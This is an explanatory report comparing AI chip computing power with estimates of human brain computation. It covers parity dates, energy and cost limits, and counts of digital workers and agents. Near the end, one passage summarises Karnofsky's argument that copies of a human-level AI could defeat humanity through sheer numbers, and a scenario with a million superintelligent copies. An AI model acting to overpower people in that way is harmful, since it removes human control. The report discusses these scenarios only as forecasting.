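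AI Impacts chose the measure partly because spikes are easier to count than whatever operations a brain performs, and partly because the brain uses so much of its energy and volume to send signals. But the estimate leaves out all communication within neurons. AI Impacts also assumes the brain's network is similar to the test's, even though a neuron has several thousand connections and a point in the test network averages 32. It expects this difference to matter little.

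A larger problem is that today's AI systems don't do the kind of computation Graph 500 tests. A language model mostly multiplies blocks of numbers in a predictable order, so a computer with a low TEPS score may still run it well. TEPS is more useful for estimating the computing power needed to simulate a brain's wiring than the power needed to do a person's job.

### The Inference Performance Index

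In November 2026, Epoch AI published the Inference Performance Index, a measure designed for the work that AI chips do. It accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). The index estimates how much work each chip could do on the same AI-agent workloads, in units of one GB300, a recent Nvidia chip.

The index and FLOP/s give very different comparisons of chips. Nexithon Technologies reports that the index gives a GB300 about 25 times the inference capacity of an H100, although it has only 2.5 times the FLOP/s at eight bits. The index also gives GB300s in groups of 72 about 1.9 times the capacity per chip of B300s in groups of eight, which use the same silicon. These figures are modelled, but test results also show a large gap between chip generations. In Nvidia results reported in Wccftech's *NVIDIA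 GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, each GB300 ran 57.5 agents at once, about 40 times as many as the 1.4 on each H200.

A million GB300s can therefore do as much eight-bit arithmetic as 2.5 million H100s, and as much agent work as 25 million. Inference capacity has also grown faster than computing capacity. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li compares that increase with one of 2.6× for computing capacity. Estimates of AI's useful work based on FLOP/s alone will miss much of the recent growth.

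The index can't be used to determine when AI will reach parity with humanity, because a brain cannot run a language model and so has no score. Scores also depend on the chosen workload, so a chip that scores poorly on serving long agent sessions may still be good at training.

### Energy per operation

Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, compares systems by how many operations they perform for each joule of energy:

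| System | Operations per joule | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, a supercomputer | 5.9 × 10^10 | 64-bit FLOP, sustained in a test |
| Nvidia B200 | 4 × 10^12 | 16-bit FLOP, peak, sparse |
| Nvidia B200 | 4 × 10^13 | 4-bit FLOP, peak, sparse |
| Human brain | 5 × 10^13 to 5 × 10^15 | Estimated equivalent in FLOP |
| Landauer limit at 300 kelvins | 3.5 × 10^20 | Single-bit operations |

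The rows use different units. A FLOP involves many operations on single bits, a 64-bit FLOP takes more work than a 4-bit one, and peak speeds differ from sustained speeds. Sharma warns that comparisons across the rows are only qualitative.

The 4-bit figure for the B200 also looks too high. At 9 × 10^15 FLOP/s and about 1,000 watts, the chip would perform 9 × 10^12 operations per joule, or 1.8 × 10^13 with the sparse doubling, less than half of what the table gives. With this lower figure, Nvidia's newer Rubin chip, at about 2.5 × 10^13, is more efficient than the B200, contrary to one of Sharma's observations.

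Sharma calculates the brain's row by dividing an assumed 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s by 20 watts, not by measuring energy per operation, so the result is only as good as the assumption. For current AI hardware, Sharma uses 10^12 operations per joule, to allow for memory, cooling and idle time. On those figures, the brain is 50 to 5,000 times as efficient as the hardware. At 10^13 FLOP/s, the low end of Carlsmith's range, it would be only half as efficient.

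Estimates of this kind can produce almost any answer, as Sandberg pointed out in response to the physicist Lawrence Krauss. Krauss argued in 2015 that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, close to humanity's entire power use. Sandberg calculated that this implied about 4 × 10^20 operations per second for one brain, assuming average computers of the time. With Sharma's central figure of 10^16 operations per second and today's hardware, the same argument gives 10 kilowatts, a billionth of Krauss's figure.

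Sandberg also objects that a machine need not do a task the way a brain does. A computer can add a thousand numbers in microseconds, while a person takes about an hour, even though the person's brain performs a huge number of operations in that hour. Energy per finished task is a better way to compare useful work than energy per operation, but it has to be calculated separately for each task.

### Ten bits per second

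The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister studied the brain's output rather than its internal activity. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), they estimated that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second, across tasks as different as typing, movement and memory.

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains the measure as how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person can remove each second. A fast typist at 120 words a minute enters about ten characters a second. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. Hitting a key harder or blinking between keystrokes adds nothing to this rate, because the text stays the same.

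The estimate of 10 bits per second does not measure how much computation the brain does. A chess player may think for ten minutes before choosing one of 30 legal moves, and that choice carries at most five bits. By Moravec's count, a single retina sends the brain ten million detections a second, nearly all of which do not show up in what the person types. For 8.2 billion people, the estimate adds up to 82 gigabits per second, which one fast network cable can carry without doing any of the computation that those people's brains do.

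As a measure of output, though, the figure puts AI far ahead. At five characters to a word, a stream of 32 tokens per second carries about 120 bits per second, as much as 12 fast typists produce. The whole Vera Rubin system, handling 1,536 requests at once, produces as much text as about 18,000 typists. Measured in operations per second, it matches at most 3,600 brains, even using Sharma's figure for the chip's sparse speed at four bits. Neither comparison measures the quality of the text.

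### Which comparisons hold in every unit?

Whether a brain or a chip ranks higher depends on the unit. The table uses Carlsmith's central estimate for arithmetic. For memory, the assumption is that a computer imitating the brain would store one byte per synapse and read it whenever a spike arrived. The H100's output is for the 70-billion-weight model with a single user.

| What is compared | One brain | One H100 | H100s needed to match one brain |
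|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^15 FLOP/s | 1 |
| Reading from memory | 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 bytes/s | 3.35 × 10^12 bytes/s | 5 to 190 |
| Storage | 10^14 to 10^15 bytes | 8 × 10^10 bytes | 1,250 to 12,500 |
| Written output | 10 bits/s | 180 bits/s | 0.06 |

Whether brains or chips are more energy-efficient also depends on the measure. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, it does as much arithmetic on 20 watts as an H100 does on hundreds. But if each Rubin chip draws 2,300 watts, the top of Sharma's range, the 72-chip system uses about 9 watts of chip power for each typist whose output it matches.

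The growth of AI hardware depends less on the choice of unit. From the H100 to the B200, 16-bit arithmetic speed, memory size and memory speed each slightly more than doubled. The human total barely changes from year to year, so if this growth continued, AI hardware would eventually pass it in any of these units, though at different dates. If capacity doubled every year, AI hardware would match the human total in memory speed about two to eight years after matching it in arithmetic, and in memory size ten to fourteen years after.

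AI would not need as much storage as all human brains to do the same amount of work, because hundreds of users can share one stored copy of a model, while every person has different synapses.

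## How much computing power does AI have, and when would it pass humanity's total?

By mid-2026, chipmakers had sold AI chips totaling about 31 million H100-equivalents, or 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP/s. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate, that equals 31 million human brains, or 0.4 percent of humanity's total. With an estimate of 10^13 FLOP/s per brain, it equals 3.1 billion brains, more than a third of the total. The total computing power sold grew 2.6 times in a year, so for all but the lowest brain estimates, when AI passes humanity's total depends mainly on how long such growth can last.

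### Counting the chips

Few chipmakers publish how many AI chips they sell. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, contains estimates that its researchers work out from financial reports, company statements and press coverage. Epoch AI attributes over 60 percent of the total computing power to Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the researchers count them:

1. Take the revenue from AI computing that Nvidia reports each quarter.
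2. Divide it among chip models, using what Nvidia tells investors about its sales.
3. Divide each model's revenue by its estimated price, which gives a number of chips.
4. Multiply by the chip's speed relative to an H100.

For the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, the second step gives about $126 billion in revenue through October 2025. At roughly $30,000 each, that is 4.2 million chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced totals for the same period, excluding China, of 4 million Hopper chips and 6 million of the newer Blackwell chips. He counted each Blackwell chip twice because it contains two pieces of silicon, so the actual number was 3 million. Epoch AI's full model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.5 million Blackwells, which is close to Huang's totals for an estimate that starts from revenue.

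The evidence for other companies is weaker. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and pays the chip company Broadcom to produce them. Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's statements, and the price per chip from the cost of the parts plus Broadcom's profit margin. It relies on outside analysts for Huawei. It is least confident in its figures for Amazon, which it bases partly on the size of Amazon's known data centers.

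Most of the estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. They leave out gaming chips, chips for self-driving cars and chips from smaller designers, and they don't subtract retired chips. They also include chips that haven't been installed yet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts sales through the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. About 16 million of these were running then if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

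Epoch AI compares chips by their peak speed at eight bits instead of 16, which rarely changes a chip's speed relative to an H100.

Electricity use gives a rough check on the count. Sharma assumed that AI used 5 to 30 percent of the power consumed by all data centers in 2024, and from that estimated AI's computing power at 1.8 to 11 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Epoch AI estimates that the stock of chips tripled in 2025, which implies about 7 million H100-equivalents, or 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, at the end of 2024. That is within Sharma's range, but the range is so wide that many other estimates would be too.

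### Growth in sales and growth in the stock

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. These rates are for new sales, and the total stock, which is the sum of all sales so far, can grow at quite a different rate.

In mid-2025 the stock was about 12 million H100-equivalents, and chipmakers added about 4 million in each of the next two quarters. If sales then grew at 2.5 times a year, chipmakers added about 5 million in the first quarter of 2026 and 6 million in the second, bringing the stock to 31 million. Multiplying 12 million by 2.6, Li's growth figure for the year to mid-2026, gives the same total. Chipmakers had sold more than 60 percent of that computing power in the previous twelve months. If sales have stayed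 on that trend, the stock will be almost 50 million by the end of 2026.

Chip sales and the total stock of chips are growing at similar rates at the moment because sales have been growing fast for several years. If sales levelled off, the stock would keep growing. For example, if chipmakers sold 10 million H100-equivalents in every quarter of 2027, about as many as the trend gives for the last quarter of 2026, the stock would still increase by about 80 percent that year.

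Growth may be slowing. Epoch AI earlier found that the stock had grown by about 3.3 times a year since 2022, faster than the latest figure. Bogaart and colleagues see some signs that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had not yet recorded any revenue from its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Meanwhile, Google's supply has accelerated. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s and twice the computing power it shipped the quarter before. That would be about a quarter of all sales if the total followed the trend.

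### The date of parity

With a steady growth rate, the calculation is:

years to parity = log(humanity's total ÷ present stock) ÷ log(growth per year)

At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, humanity's total is 8.2 billion H100-equivalents, 265 times the stock in mid-2026. If the stock grows 2.6-fold each year, it would match that total in 5.8 years, in the spring of 2032. The table repeats the calculation for other brain estimates and for slower growth.

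| FLOP/s for one brain | Humanity's total in H100-equivalents | Parity at 2.6× a year | Parity at 2× a year | Parity at 1.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 82 million | mid-2027 | late 2027 | late 2028 |
| 10^15 | 8.2 billion | 2032 | 2034 | 2040 |
| 10^17 | 820 billion | 2037 | 2041 | 2051 |
| 10^21 | 8.2 quadrillion | 2046 | 2054 | 2074 |

The dates in the 2.6× column are the same if we start from the older figure of 20 million at the end of 2025, because the newer figure lies on the same curve.

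Uncertainty about the number of chips has little effect on the crossing dates. If computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, a stock of chips 1.5 times larger or smaller would move the dates by five months. Counting only the third of peak speed that a typical large training run achieves delays them by fourteen months. A hundredfold change in the brain estimate moves them by almost five years, or by more than eleven years if growth slows to 1.5-fold a year.

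The rows also differ in how far they extend the trend. The first requires one more year of growth, and much of that supply is probably already on order. The second requires the stock to grow 265-fold. The last requires it to grow by a factor of 265 million over two decades, which is further than anyone has good grounds to extrapolate.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, projected that installed capacity would grow by a factor of 2.3 each year. At that rate, AI would match humanity's total in early 2033, assuming each brain performs 10^15 operations per second.

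### How the same calculation looked in 2015

AI Impacts' *Global computing capacity* estimated that all the world's computers had a combined capacity of between 2 × 10^20 and 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s at the end of 2015. The group divided annual spending on hardware by the price of the cheapest computing available, about $3 per billion FLOP/s, and assumed that machines last three years. It then raised the bottom of the range to match a detailed inventory of the world's computers in 2007. AI Impacts now labels the page out of date and says it may have been inaccurate even in 2015.

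AI Impacts compared its 2015 estimate of the world's computing power with a median brain estimate of 10^18 FLOP/s, which made all the world's hardware equal to 200 to 1,500 brains. With a brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, the same hardware would have equaled 200,000 to 1.5 million brains. The AI chips in the 2026 stock alone have 20 to 155 times the computing power that AI Impacts estimated for all computers in 2015, although part of that increase comes from using lower-precision numbers.

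AI Impacts inferred that the world's computing capacity had grown by no more than 25 percent a year since 2007. Extending that rate from the 2015 range gives parity at 10^15 between 2054 and 2063. The group also considered 86 percent, the annual growth rate of special-purpose chips' capacity between 1986 and 2007, which gives parity between 2029 and 2033. Forecasters who agreed about the brain and the existing hardware could therefore have disagreed by thirty years by extending different past growth rates. The faster rate turned out to be the better guide because companies began spending far more on one kind of chip. If that spending falls, forecasts that extend recent growth could give dates that are too early.

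### How much power would parity take?

All human brains together run on about 164 gigawatts. The world's AI hardware already draws "tens of gigawatts", according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, but it has well under 1 percent of humanity's total computing capacity if each brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s.

Sharma calculates the most computation that a given energy supply could support:

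ceiling = world power use × share spent on computing × operations per joule

Humanity uses energy of all kinds, including fuel for cars and heating, at an average rate of 20 terawatts (2 × 10^13 watts). If computers used all of that energy and performed 10^12 FLOP per joule, they would perform 2 × 10^25 FLOP/s. At Sharma's preferred estimate of 10^16 FLOP/s per brain, that would equal 2 billion brains, a quarter of humanity's total. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, it would equal 20 billion brains, more than twice humanity's total.

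Data centers of every kind used 0.24 percent of the world's energy in 2024. Sharma concludes that the limit on AI is how much energy people choose to give it, rather than how much exists. This conclusion conflicts with Sharma's own central figures, which imply that at today's efficiency AI would fall short of humanity's total even if it used all the world's energy.

If each human brain performs 10^15 operations per second, AI would need 8.2 terawatts to match all of them combined. That is 41 percent of humanity's energy use, 50 times the power those brains use, and 16 times the figure Musk gave at Davos for average US electricity use.

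Sharma's efficiency figure is slightly high for existing data centers. OpenAI ended 2025 with 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That is 0.9 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, even with every chip at peak speed. By Epoch AI's figures, the Anthropic-Amazon data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts, or 0.6 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that 15 million H100-equivalents need over 10 gigawatts. If that power figure covers only the chips, whole data centers are about as efficient as OpenAI's, since a site draws about twice as much power as its chips.

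Better chips would reduce the power needed in direct proportion:

| FLOP/s for one brain | Power at 10^12 FLOP per joule | At 10^13 | At 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 82 gigawatts | 8.2 gigawatts | 0.8 gigawatts |
| 10^15 | 8.2 terawatts | 820 gigawatts | 82 gigawatts |
| 10^17 | 820 terawatts | 82 terawatts | 8.2 terawatts |

Sharma considers three scenarios for 2035, with efficiencies of 10^13, 10^14 and 10^15 FLOP per joule. Recent progress supports only the lowest. OpenAI's power capacity has tripled each year while its computing power has quadrupled, so its efficiency has improved by about a third a year. *AI in 2030* gives annual growth of 2.3 times for computing capacity and 1.6 times for energy, which implies that efficiency improves by about 44 percent a year. At these rates, a tenfold improvement takes six to eight years and a hundredfold improvement takes twice as long.

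By 2032, energy efficiency would be five to eight times better than in 2026. Matching humanity's total, at 10^15 operations per second per brain, would then take 1 to 1.6 terawatts, or two to three times US electricity use.

Official forecasts are far below that. Sharma reports that the International Energy Agency expects all data centers to draw an average of about 110 gigawatts in 2030. If all of that power went to AI chips, and efficiency improved at the rates above, it could run between 400 and 570 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year. The trend behind the 2032 date would put the number at 2.3 billion. Either the agency's forecast is much too low or the stock of working chips will fall behind the trend before 2030.

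Some companies are planning on a larger scale. The Stargate project, led by OpenAI and its partners, aims for 10 gigawatts by 2029. Terafab, which Musk announced in March 2026, is supposed to produce enough chips each year to draw more than a terawatt of power. At 10^12 FLOP per joule, a terawatt of chips would equal a billion H100s, and a little over eight years of production would match all human brains if each performs 10^15 FLOP per second. Sharma notes that construction of Terafab had not yet begun. Even if the factory met its target, using its chips would require building a terawatt of data centers each year.

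### Memory chips and money

Chip factories have to expand as well. Each AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. Joining the memory to the processor is called advanced packaging and takes specialised equipment. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies this memory and packaging, rather than making the processors themselves, as the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025.

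Such shortages can last for years because new memory plants take a long time to build, but they are not permanent. Cost is a bigger problem. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI prices at $10 to $20 a gigabyte. If each H100-equivalent had the same amount, the memory for parity at 10^15 would cost between $6.6 trillion and $13 trillion. Using less memory per unit of computing power would save money but make the chips worse at running large models for many users.

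The New Carlisle data center cost about $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, 8.2 billion H100-equivalents would cost $410 trillion, more than three years of the world's economic output.

Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. To buy 2.6 times as much computing power each year as the year before, companies would therefore have to double their spending annually. Spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. If it doubled every year, it would reach $16 trillion in 2030 and $64 trillion in 2032, more than half of what the world produces today.

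Actual spending has grown more slowly than this calculation requires. The largest cloud companies increased their spending by about 70 percent in 2025, yet the stock of chips still tripled, so the 30 percent figure may understate recent gains. But even if spending grew by only 70 percent a year, it would reach $24 trillion in 2032, about a fifth of today's world output.

AI Impacts used a similar test in 2015. It rejected another researcher's much higher estimate of the world's computing capacity because that estimate implied spending more than a tenth of world output on hardware. On the current trend, spending would pass a tenth of world output in 2030 or 2031. In mid-2030 the stock of AI chips would be about 1.4 billion H100-equivalents, a sixth of what parity requires at 10^15 FLOP/s per brain.

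Companies could pay such sums only if AI made the economy grow much faster. Epoch AI says the leading AI companies could keep up their growth only under the same condition. In June 2026, it projected that investment by five of the largest cloud companies would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year. From then on, they would have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on savings to keep expanding at the same pace.

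The stock of AI computing power would keep growing even if spending stopped growing. If spending stayed at its late-2026 level and each dollar bought 30 percent more computing power every year, parity at 10^13 would still come in 2027, because sales are already so large. Parity at 10^15, Carlsmith's central estimate, would come in about 2042, or roughly a year later if worn-out chips are taken into account. For that estimate, 2032 is close to the earliest plausible date unless growth speeds up again, and a date between the mid-2030s and the early 2040s would require much less of the world economy.

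### One data center or one company

All these dates are for the world's AI chips taken together. A single data center or company has much less:

| Hardware | H100-equivalents | Brain-equivalents at 10^13 FLOP/s | At 10^15 | At 10^17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI chips sold by mid-2026 | 31 million | 3.1 billion | 31 million | 310,000 |
| Google's chips, end of 2025 | 5 million | 500 million | 5 million | 50,000 |
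| Chips used by OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.7 million | 170 million | 1.7 million | 17,000 |
| Colossus 2, as planned for July 2026 | 1.1 million | 110 million | 1.1 million | 11,000 |

Google's figure includes the chips it rents to customers, and OpenAI rents most of what it uses.

The largest data center operating in May 2026, according to Epoch AI, was Meta's Prometheus, with computing power equivalent to 760,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Colossus 2, which Musk's company SpaceXAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, was due to pass it in July. The computing power of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, faster than the world's total AI computing power has grown. At that rate, one site would match all human brains around the start of 2034, assuming 10^15 operations per second per brain. If efficiency kept improving at recent rates, that site would draw around a terawatt,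 twice the average electricity use of the United States.

Builders' plans imply a slower pace. The largest site on Epoch AI's list of future data centers is Meta's Hyperion, at 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. Going from Colossus 2 to Hyperion in eighteen months means doubling capacity about every ten months. At that rate, a single site would not match all human brains combined until 2037, assuming 10^15 FLOP/s per brain. Developers can get past the limits of one site by linking several, and *AI in 2030* predicts that they will spread large jobs over more data centers to ease the demand for power.

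Most systems use only a small share of the world's chips. *AI in 2030* estimates that one of the largest training runs uses about 2.5 percent of installed capacity while it lasts. That share of the mid-2026 stock is nearly 800,000 H100-equivalents, about the size of Prometheus.

OpenAI's fleet grew from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If it kept quadrupling every year, it would reach humanity's total, at 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, in early 2032, slightly before the world's whole stock of AI chips did. That is impossible, because OpenAI would need more chips than exist. A company can grow faster than the world's stock only until it holds every chip, and after that it can grow only as fast as chipmakers expand production. If OpenAI's fleet instead grew 2.6-fold a year from the end of 2025, as fast as the world's stock,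 it would match all human brains in late 2034.

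## How many human workers could the same hardware replace?

The dates for parity with humanity depend mostly on how much computation one brain does, which nobody can measure directly. Another method doesn't require an estimate for the brain. It divides the amount of work AI chips produce in a day by the amount one person gets done in a working day, which gives a number of digital workers. A digital worker is the amount of AI running time that does as much as one human worker, on tasks the AI can do. Ten million digital workers might therefore do as much debugging or translation as ten million people, without being able to do every job those people can.

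### Counting tokens

Three researchers at Epoch AI, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Anson Ho and Jaime Sevilla, tried this in October 2025, in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* They measured work in tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes, and they used GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time. The calculation goes like this:

1. OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used about 44 percent of them, or 480,000, for inference. At a utilisation of 5 to 30 percent, those chips perform about 10^25 FLOP a day.
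2. GPT-5 probably uses 50 to 300 billion weights for each token, with two operations per weight, so a token takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP. The chips could then produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.
3. As a check, ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day. If each took 4,000 tokens, and software that connects directly to the model added another quarter, GPT-5 was producing about 20 trillion tokens a day.
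4. A mixture of the two estimates has a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.
5. People think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day.
6. Dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.

The last step assumes that a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought. To test that, the researchers used results from METR, which times skilled people on software tasks and checks whether AI models can complete the same tasks. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. Over an eight-hour day, that is 800,000 to 8 million tokens, or 3 to 33 times the human figure, which reduces the estimate from 80 million workers to between 2.4 and 24 million.

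Neither conversion is clearly right. GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens to translate a text than a person would think while translating it, but many more than a person would think while fixing a program. The researchers combined the two conversions and estimated a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90 percent range from 400,000 to about 300 million.

They also noted that Google's models were processing about 35 trillion tokens a day, which made 19 trillion look reasonable. But Google's total very likely includes the text its models read as well as the text they write. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla assume that Google's models read eight tokens for each one they write. If so, the models wrote only about 4 trillion tokens a day in 2025, and the comparison does little to support OpenAI's figure.

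Seven million digital workers would be more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, or about 15 workers for each H100-equivalent. If the rest of the world's chips ran workers at the same rate, and their owners also used 44 percent of them for inference, the mid-2026 stock could run about 200 million digital workers, compared with a human workforce of about 3.6 billion. Scaling up the low and high estimates in the same way gives a range of 11 million to 8.5 billion, so the token method is hardly more precise than the estimates for the brain.

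### Why the brain-based count is lower

The researchers also counted workers the older way, by dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a brain. Spread over the 86,400 seconds in a day, 10^25 FLOP is 1.16 × 10^20 FLOP/s. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, that equals about 116,000 brains. Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000 and describes it as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but the division gives a much smaller gap:

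7,000,000 ÷ 116,000 ≈ 60

A ratio of 500 would fit a result of around 50 million workers. Epoch AI's *Jaime Sevilla*, a page listing Sevilla's publications, describes the finding as "tens of millions of digital workers", so the larger ratio may come from an earlier version of the calculation.

Part of the 60-fold gap comes from the length of the working day. The brain-based count is based on running each brain 24 hours a day, while the token count is based on an eight-hour day. If the brains also ran for eight hours a day, the same chips would equal about 350,000 brains, and the gap would fall to 20-fold.

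| What one worker needs for a day | Amount | Workers on OpenAI's inference chips |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens at the speed of human thought | 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
| Tokens GPT-5 uses on software tasks, low | 800,000 tokens | 24 million |
| Tokens GPT-5 uses on software tasks, high | 8 million tokens | 2.4 million |
| A brain at 10^15 FLOP/s for 8 hours | 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP | 350,000 |
| A brain at 10^15 FLOP/s for 24 hours | 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP | 116,000 |

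The rest of the gap looks less strange when we calculate the computation per worker. If 10^25 FLOP a day supports 7 million workers, each one uses about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in a working day, or 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s over eight hours. That is a twentieth of Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain, but it is inside his main range of 10^13 to 10^17, so the two methods don't contradict each other. A programmer's brain also handles vision, balance and hearing, which a language model doesn't need for its work.

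The token count also covers only tasks that GPT-5 could already do, and software may be unusually efficient at those. The method cannot produce an estimate for a task that the model fails however long it runs. The brain-based count covers everything a person can do, but it assumes that somebody has written the necessary software.

### Agents that never sleep

A year later, Epoch AI asked a similar question about the whole industry. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) starts from high-bandwidth memory, the bottleneck on AI chip production. This memory is also convenient to count because very little of it goes into anything else. According to Epoch AI, the four largest AI chip designers took over 90 percent of it by value in 2025.

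Li and Bye converted projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027 into an equivalent number of GB300 chips, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once. An agent here means one continuously running session of a model such as those behind the coding tools Claude Code and Codex. Elliot Stewart reports in the October 8, 2026 issue of Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, that the chips could run about 30 to 170 million agents on the best models. The estimate is 30 to 60 million with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 1.9 billion with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model.

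Agents don't sleep or take weekends off, so the next step is to convert their hours into full-time jobs:

168 hours in a week ÷ 40 hours in a working week = 4.2 full-time employees per agent

The agents on the best models would then work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees, and the 1.9 billion agents on cheap models would work as many hours as 8 billion employees. For comparison, about 100 million people in the United States do knowledge work.

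These figures don't assume an especially optimistic supply of hardware. In the Nvidia tests that Wccftech reported, each GB300 ran 57.5 agents. At that rate, 1.9 billion agents need 33 million GB300s, which have the combined arithmetic speed of about 80 million H100s. If chip sales follow their recent trend, manufacturers will sell about 120 million H100-equivalents over the three years. The same 33 million chips would run only one or two Fable 5 agents each. The difference between tens of millions of agents and 2 billion therefore comes mostly from the choice of model, and the two groups of agents couldn't do the same jobs.

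The factor of 4.2 is a maximum because it assumes enough work to keep every agent busy day and night. Many agents work alongside people and stop when those people go home. Emberson and Sevilla mention that Anthropic has cut customers' quotas at peak hours and rewarded them for using its models at other times, which suggests that demand is higher during the day. The count also assumes that every chip runs agents. If developers kept 44 percent of their chips for inference, as OpenAI did, the best models would work as many hours as about 60 to 310 million employees. Data centers may also take longer to build than the chips take to make.

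An agent may also do more or less work in an hour than a person does. Emberson and Sevilla assume that users expect at least 35 tokens per second, or 126,000 an hour. At that speed, an agent that needed as many tokens as GPT-5 would take between 48 minutes and eight hours to do a task that takes a person one hour. At the slow end, agents working as many hours as 140 million employees would do the work of about 18 million. Li and Bye point out that agents can also be much faster than people, though the quality of their work varies. Their figures are best read as estimates of available working hours, and only the 2025 study tries to estimate how many people's work gets done.

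Agents also need more hardware than a count of the tokens they write would suggest. At each step, the model has to read everything in the session so far, including its instructions, the files it has opened and the results of earlier steps. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents account for 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models, compared with 1.4 trillion for humans. Most of the agents' tokens are text the model has already processed.

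*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a speed test based on long coding sessions, in which chips could reuse stored results for more than 95 percent of the text they had to read. The paper says such sessions now make up most of the traffic on AI systems in use. Dividing total tokens processed by 240,000 would therefore count the same page as new work each time an agent reread it.

### Copies of a newly trained model

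An older calculation starts from training. In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that whoever built the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. He wanted to show that such systems could be dangerous through their numbers alone. The arithmetic is:

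copies running for a year = training FLOP ÷ (FLOP/s for one copy × 31.5 million seconds)

If one copy needs 10^15 FLOP/s, running 300 million of them for a year takes about 10^31 FLOP. The figure is therefore right only if training the first human-level AI takes about that much computation. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models whose details are public, with about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 250,000 times less.

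Training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference, so the computation that trained an existing model could instead produce about three tokens for each token of training data. Meta trained a model on about 15 trillion tokens, so the same computation could produce about 45 trillion. If a person thinks at a rate of 240,000 tokens a day for 250 working days a year, that output equals a year's thinking for 750,000 people. At the rate GPT-5 uses tokens on software tasks, it equals a year's work for between 22,000 and 225,000 people.

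Companies no longer put nearly everything into training and then find themselves with a huge amount of spare hardware, as Karnofsky imagined. OpenAI was already using 44 percent of its chips to serve customers in 2025, and one of the largest training runs occupies only about 2.5 percent of the world's AI computing power. If 44 percent of the world's mid-2026 stock of AI chips runs models, that is 17 times as much hardware as such a training run uses, though many companies share it. Estimates based on training compute therefore understate how many copies of a model the world could run.

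Heavy use of inference also limits how many AI workers a developer could deploy at once. Models now reason at length before they answer, and agents take many steps, so each copy needs more hardware. The chips are also already in use. A developer with a new model would have to take hardware away from paying customers, and most of the capacity would pass from the old model to its replacement. A large population of AI workers would then arrive through a series of upgrades, without the sudden jump that the 2022 calculation suggests.

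Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts that the leading developer will have 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. It would use 6 percent of this computing power, mostly on specialised chips, to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking at 50 times human speed. The copies' research would use another 35 percent for experiments and 20 percent for generating training data.

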